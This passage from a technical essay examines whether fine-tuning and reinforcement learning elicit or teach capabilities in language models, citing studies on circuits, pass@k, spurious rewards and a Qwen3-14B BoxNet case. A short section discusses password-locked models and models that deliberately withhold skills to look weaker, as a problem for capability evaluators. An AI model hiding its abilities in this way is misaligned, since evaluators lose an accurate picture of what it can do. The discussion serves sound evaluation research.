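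The first half of that conclusion has better support. A few fixed vectors can't contain the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the base model must have supplied most of the mathematics, although the reasoning model determined when to add a vector and which one. The evidence for the second half, that imitation installs new steps, is that Venhoff and colleagues found no vectors that worked, and they acknowledge that their search may have been inadequate. Still, the vectors recovered almost nothing for the same pair of Llama models that Ward and colleagues studied, as we would expect if, consistent with Ward and colleagues' finding, the base model had the signal for backtracking but not the machinery to act on it.

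Another way to look for new features is to use a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains that each feature has one vector for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model. The length of the original model's vector divided by the sum of both lengths is near 0.5 for a shared feature and near 1 for one found only in the original. If the length is 0.1 in the original and 1.9 in the fine-tuned model, the ratio is 0.05, which suggests that fine-tuning added the feature. But a shared feature can still have a new use. For example, the backtracking signal would probably count as shared, although only the reasoning model uses it.

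### Random networks contain circuits too

Finding a circuit in the original model isn't enough to show that the model had the capability. A sufficiently large random network also contains subnetworks, called strong lottery tickets, that would perform the task if someone deleted everything else. If any subnetwork counts as an existing circuit, training a random network only brings out what was already there, and the trivialization objection succeeds again.

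Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a more demanding test can fail in the same way. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable by changing the corresponding activations, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a complicated enough map can match *any* network to *any* algorithm.

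They confirmed this on a task in which a model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". Randomly initialized language models couldn't do the task, but with complicated maps they matched an algorithm for it 100% of the time. The maps produced the match, much as the large probes could learn almost any tagging.

As pretraining went on, simpler maps were enough, so limiting the map's complexity can help. Researchers usually allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this restriction, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causally active variable non-linearly. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, so a linear map could miss a real circuit. Sutter and colleagues see no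 principled way to choose how complex a map may be.

### Requiring the circuit to do causal work already

A natural reply is that the model must already use the circuit before fine-tuning. Disabling only the circuit in that model must affect its outputs as we would expect if the circuit performed the skill. The 72 entity-tracking heads meet this requirement because Llama-7B relied on them before fine-tuning. A lottery ticket in a random network doesn't meet it, because the rest of the network drowns out its results. The random transformers that learned modular addition don't meet it either, because their frozen layers did nothing useful for addition until Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings.

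This requirement can also settle the case of balancing parentheses, where a limit on the number of fine-tuning examples could favor a random network over a model that withholds the skill. The withholding model has to work out the right answer to give the wrong one 99% of the time. Disabling the circuit that does this would leave the model guessing, whereas the random network already guesses and would still guess whichever part we disabled.

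Password-locked models are harder to check, because their circuits for solving difficult problems may be idle without the password. Disabling an idle circuit changes nothing, so an evaluator who doesn't have the password could wrongly conclude that the model lacks the skill.

The test could instead require that the circuit causally affects the output on *some* input. The locked model would then pass, because its circuit affects the output when the prompt contains the password. But the allowed inputs would need a limit too, because a suitable soft prompt can make even Hsu and Lai's random attention layer perform useful computation. Limiting the inputs to ordinary text of moderate length would exclude those soft prompts, although the evaluator would still have to find an input that activates the circuit.

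Some capabilities only partly meet the requirement. The backtracking signal exists in the base model but doesn't cause backtracking there, so on this test the base model had only an ingredient of the skill. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* describes a case closer to elicitation. Before any fine-tuning for the task, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence already matched its actual uncertainty better than chance. Training improved the match, and interventions on the related internal directions changed the stated confidence while mostly preserving the accuracy of the answers.

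### Old parts in a new combination

Fine-tuning may also join two working circuits that the original model never used together. Before a model learns the invented operation ◇, its multiplication and subtraction circuits already help produce its answers to ordinary arithmetic problems, but nothing connects the symbol ◇ to them. Fine-tuning elicited the skill if we apply the test to each circuit separately, but taught it if we apply the test to the whole path from question to answer.

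Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the circuit for two-step problems that combine subtraction and multiplication, such as (61 − 45) × 45, with the merged circuits for the two separate operations. Of the 100 most important connections in the two-step circuit, 69 were also in the merged circuits' top 100. When they compared the top 1,000 of each, only 470 matched. The separate circuits are a fair approximation of the combined one, but before fine-tuning the Pythia model solved only 0.9% of the two-step problems.

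Several experiments on behavior suggest that combining skills is itself something a model has to learn:

- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to test whether models could combine facts stored in their weights with facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning produced this combined skill only in models that had already mastered both separate skills.
- In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models trained without a third of the basic skills didn't recover them through reinforcement learning alone. Adding those skills to the training separately didn't carry over well to longer combinations, but adding examples that combined them did.
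- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on separate skills often improved those skills without reliably improving tasks that combine them.

For a skill like this, an evaluator can report that the model already had the parts and that fine-tuning taught it to combine them. That is more informative than "elicited" or "taught". The distinction matters for safety because a model may be able to perform every step of a cyberattack and still be unable to carry one out. But the evaluator has to decide beforehand what counts as a part. If multiplying two numbers inside a single neuron is enough, even a random network has all the parts of every skill.

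### What current tools can show in large models

Circuit methods work best on tasks with short answers. Prakash and colleagues could measure how each head affected the probability of one word, such as "apple". A working piece of malware may take thousands of tokens, and many different programs would work, so there is no single word to measure. Evaluators also need access to the weights and activations of both models, which an API doesn't normally provide.

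Even with full access, the results can be hard to interpret. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits in reasoning models with those in their base models. Imitation training activated many heads that were not in the base model's circuits, while reinforcement learning activated few, and these kept changing during training. This agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion.

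But when Park and colleagues disabled some of the newly active heads, the effects were inconsistent. In a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to imitate R1, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. The 7-billion-weight version's score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Disabling heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the smaller model's score to zero on all four tests, so even a large drop doesn't show that a head is specific to reasoning.

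The location of the changes can also be misleading. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, used reinforcement learning to train 10,000 numbers in an adapter for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. When they chose the numbers with the most useful gradients, the score on grade-school math problems rose from 9.5% to 64.2%. With 10,000 random ones, it reached only 9.8%. This gap alone doesn't show that the chosen numbers adjust an existing mathematics circuit, because under supervised fine-tuning, random choices usually did almost as well as chosen ones. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference between the two methods to the noisier updates in reinforcement learning, which mostly cancel out except in a few places. A small, concentrated change may therefore reflect the training method as much as any circuit the model had before.

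## A worked judgement: reasoning gained through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits problems with checkable answers, because a program can grade every attempt. A base model often solves far more of these problems after such training. Researchers disagree about whether the training teaches the model to reason or brings out reasoning that it learned in pretraining.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from Alibaba with 14 billion weights, on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, or about 1.6 million attempts in all. Its mathematics scores rose. Although it had trained only on mathematics, its score on BoxNet, a task from the puzzle collection Reasoning Gym, also rose, from 3.8% to 9.9%.

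Whether the base model could already solve the problems that the trained model solves depends first on how many attempts the base model gets.

### Counting successes over many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 63% in 100 attempts and more than 99.99% in 1,000. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 60%, pass@1 on that problem rises from 1% to 60%, but pass@1,000 can barely rise.

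Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning for several Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

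On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, a stronger model whose solutions it was trained to imitate, scored well above its base model even at large k.

### Unlimited attempts give every model every answer

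A large enough k makes this comparison uninformative. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so any answer that fits in its output has some chance of appearing. As k grows, pass@k therefore approaches 100% on every problem with such an answer, even for a randomly initialized model. The trivialization objection applies to unlimited attempts as well as to unlimited fine-tuning.

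How soon this matters depends on how easy the answer is to guess. A random guesser has a 94% chance of answering a four-choice question correctly within ten tries, since 1 − 0.75^10 is 0.94. But a guesser picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 10^15 tries to produce a particular three-token answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who knew only that would guess about 64% of them correctly with 1,024 tries per problem.

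Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually succeed, and they tried to rule out guessing at realistic values of k. They read solutions to AIME problems that the models rarely got right. The base model had solved seven of these problems. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid solution. Base models also caught up on programming problems, where a correct answer is very hard to guess because it has to pass a set of tests.

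So k needs a limit, and one sensible choice is the number of attempts someone could make and check. With an automatic checker, it is practical to try a mathematics problem a thousand times, but it isn't practical to try breaking into a guarded network that often, because an early failure may alert the defenders.

Failing every attempt also doesn't show that a model can't succeed. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would fail all 1,024 attempts about 5% of the time. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, makes the general point that a finite sample can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

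### Problems that only the trained model solves

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve. The best-known example is ProRL (2025), which trains models for much longer than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the base model was weak at letter puzzles from Reasoning Gym, and ProRL extended the range it could solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* also describes staged training that let a model solve an entire family of synthetic problems.

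Qwen3-14B's pass@1024 rose from 34.0% to 51.0% on BoxNet. It fell on much of mathematics, the subject the model had trained on, in line with Yue and colleagues' findings.

Cheng and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of reasoning, that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can produce both effects. If the base model picks a workable strategy for some puzzle once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of solving the puzzle within 1,024 attempts. If training makes that strategy 20 times as common, the chance rises to 87%, though the strategy isn't new. If training instead makes a workable strategy rarer, from one attempt in 100 to one in 100,000, the chance falls from nearly 100% to 1%.

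They also compared the strategies the two versions used on 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7% of its responses used one that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This is weak evidence that the strategies were new, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be absent from all 16 responses in 44% of cases.

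*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides better evidence of teaching, because the researchers knew everything the model had seen in pretraining. They pretrained a transformer on an invented grammar whose rules replace a letter with a string of letters, or the string with the letter. The model then had to reduce long words to a single letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that combined rules. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a". The pretraining data contained only single-rule steps.

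On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, mostly by valid shortcuts. The grader checked only the format and the final letter, so its feedback included no examples of shortcuts. Training Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits had a similar effect.

The shortcuts are new combinations of rules the pretrained model already knew. We can reasonably say that reinforcement learning taught the model these shortcuts. It is less clear that it taught the model to reduce long words, because the pretrained model might have reduced them one rule at a time if it had a higher token limit.

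Token limits also affect ordinary tests. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models, giving each model eight attempts per problem. Yang divided the gains in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and "reach". Reach is the gain from problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, having finished each one, minus the same quantity with the two models reversed. It added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After further attempts or a reading of the solutions, only five still counted as solved by the trained model alone.

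Much of the apparent gain in ability came from shorter answers. On one set of problems where training had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. By Yang's main method, the entire physics gain of ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL, came from finishing within the token limit.

This doesn't refute the earlier ProRL result, since Yang tested physics and mathematics rather than letter puzzles. The starting models had already learned to write long solutions, partly through distillation, so the comparison is weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning adds to a raw base model. Still, net gains in reach seem uncommon on standard tests. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Invisible Leash?* that more questions lost a verified success through reinforcement learning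 than gained one.

### Rewards that carry no information

Rewards that contain no information about which answers are right seem unlikely to teach a model mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training, and the table shows the gains.

| What the trainer rewarded | Gain, percentage points |
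|---|---|
| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Certain wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Attempts chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

These gains depended heavily on the model. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Even for the Qwen model, rewards other than those for right answers changed the score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the model's training data.

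One explanation is that the training algorithm favors whatever the model already tends to do. It limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and Shao and colleagues show that this limit can strengthen common behaviors even when the rewards are random. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more.

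Writing code more often can't explain the whole gain, though. If answers with and without code had stayed as accurate as before, writing code every time would have raised the score by 11.5 points, to 60.9%, but random rewards raised it by almost twice as much.

Memorization may account for some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. Random rewards may therefore have brought out remembered solutions as well as mathematical ability. The starting score probably also understated the base model's ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the base model performed much worse with the official chat template, which marks up the prompt as a conversation.

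In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of memorization by generating new arithmetic problems. They applied reinforcement learning to copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. Early copies barely improved, even with rewards for right answers. Copies from later in pretraining improved with rewards for right answers, but only a little with random rewards. For copies saved after the model had begun a further stage of training on selected data, some runs with random rewards produced large gains.

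The failure of the early copies shows that later training contributed something, but not whether it contributed the skill itself or only faster learning. Two copies both started at 3.5%, but with rewards for right answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%, so the starting score was a poor guide to what training could achieve.

Reporting only the best run can exaggerate the effect of random rewards. In one experiment, the best of 16 random-reward runs raised a copy's score by 43.5 points, from 13.5% to 57.0%, but the average gain was 13.7 points. Choosing the best of 16 runs by test score also supplies up to 4 bits of information about the right answers.

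### Reweighting what is within reach

In May 2026, *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* explained the difference between elicitation and teaching with a formula from physics, where free energy combines energy and entropy. In the version for language models, training seeks high rewards but pays a penalty for moving the outputs away from the original model's. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a constant, β. The best trade-off gives each answer a new probability proportional to

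old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^10, or about 22,000. If the base model gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, the trained model gives it 69% of the time. If the base model gives it once in 10^12 attempts, the trained model gives it only about twice in 100 million attempts.

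On this account, an update that stays close to the base model counts as elicitation because it reweights behavior already within reach. Extending that reach requires additions such as tools, rewards for intermediate steps, a search that retains promising partial solutions, or new information. Distillation provides new information through another model's solutions, which fits the results of Yue and colleagues.

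Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much a trained model's choices differ from its base model's. Reinforcement learning had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The two versions preferred different next tokens at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions and the base model's everywhere else recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. However, a few tokens can redirect a whole solution, and the substituted ones nearly doubled the average length.

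The formula doesn't provide a cutoff by itself, because its result depends on β. With β at 0.02, the odds rise by a factor of about 5 × 10^21, enough to make even the one-in-10^12 answer almost certain. Some researchers remove the penalty. In practice, training is also limited by how rarely the model produces a success to reward. With 16 attempts per round, a one-in-10^12 solution would turn up about once in 60 billion rounds.

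Qu saw this limit in experiments with small language models. Some models could perform every step of a task reliably but didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for the grader to reward. After a modest amount of training on combined steps, reinforcement learning worked. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only to reason forward from the given numbers leveled off at about 60% on harder problems. Models that had also learned to reason backward from the result did better because they had another strategy to choose from.

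The solutions within reach can also change during training. Success on easier problems makes some harder solutions likely enough to appear, and the grader can then reward them. A long run could therefore end far from the base model even if each update only reweighted solutions that were within reach at the time. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, shortcuts that replace a sequence of rules overtook single-rule steps only after about 12,500 iterations. So the free-energy account works best for short runs, and a long run still needs an overall limit.

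### Applying the cutoffs to Qwen3-14B

The proposed cutoffs give these results for Cheng and colleagues' training run:

- The number of examples points to teaching for mathematics, because 48,000 problems exceeds any limit discussed so far, although a single problem was enough for large gains in another Qwen model. It points to elicitation for BoxNet, since the training included no BoxNet puzzles.
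- Fine-tuning compute points to elicitation for both. Even if every attempt had used the maximum of 16,384 tokens, generating the attempts and learning from them would have taken only about 0.1% as much compute as pretraining on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens.
- Weight-space distance probably points to elicitation too, because the run was short and its learning rate was only one millionth. But a wide random network could also pass this test.
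- Function-space distance suggests elicitation for mathematics, judging by the small share of tokens that changed in Qwen3-4B. A cutoff on that share would still have to allow for the much longer solutions.
- The from-scratch baseline is almost useless here. A random network would almost never earn a reward, so savings would be close to 100% whatever the base model could do.
- EDL doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning. At one bit per attempt, the grader supplied at most 1.6 million bits, or about 200 kilobytes, and none of them concerned BoxNet.
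- Task complexity suggests elicitation for mathematics, since 13 trained numbers were enough for a similar gain in another Qwen model. It is less useful for BoxNet, because a short search program could probably solve such puzzles without a language model.
- Circuits suggest elicitation for mathematics, because other models trained by reinforcement learning mostly reused steps that their base models could perform. An evaluator would have to study BoxNet separately.

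For mathematics, most of these results favor elicitation, and the main exception is the number of examples. But the results aren't independent. Compute and weight-space distance both reflect a short training run, and several of the other results come from different Qwen models. The fall in pass@1024 on much of mathematics is more direct evidence that the run mainly made existing successes more common.

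BoxNet is harder to judge. Measures of the run's overall size can't explain why pass@1024 rose on BoxNet and fell on much of mathematics, because both results came from the same run. The training data contained no BoxNet puzzles, which is strong evidence that the model didn't learn the puzzle from that data. But training on mathematics could have given it a general skill, such as checking its steps, that let it solve more of the puzzles.

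These conclusions do not automatically apply to larger runs. Some developers now use at least as much compute for training after pretraining as for pretraining itself, and a verdict based on a run that used 0.1% of pretraining compute is weak evidence about such large runs.

### Wording the verdict

An evaluator could report the BoxNet result like this:

Qwen3-14B-Base solved 3.8% of the BoxNet test with one attempt per puzzle and 34.0% with 1,024. After reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems and no BoxNet puzzles, it solved 9.9% with one attempt and 51.0% with 1,024. The training took at most about 0.1% as much compute as pretraining, and the grader supplied at most 1.6 million bits of information, none of them about BoxNet. We conclude that the base model could already solve about a third of the puzzles, given 1,024 attempts and a way to check them. We don't know whether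 it could already solve the additional puzzles that the trained model solved. Early checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B barely improved on arithmetic with similar training, but we have no such control for Qwen3-14B, and no control that starts from random weights.

The bare claim would be "Qwen3-14B-Base has the ability to solve BoxNet." That is true of about a third of the puzzles when the model gets 1,024 attempts, but with one attempt it fails more than 96% of the time. Other evaluators can test the longer wording. If the base model solved the remaining puzzles in 100,000 attempts, and random guessing couldn't explain it, they would know which sentence to change.
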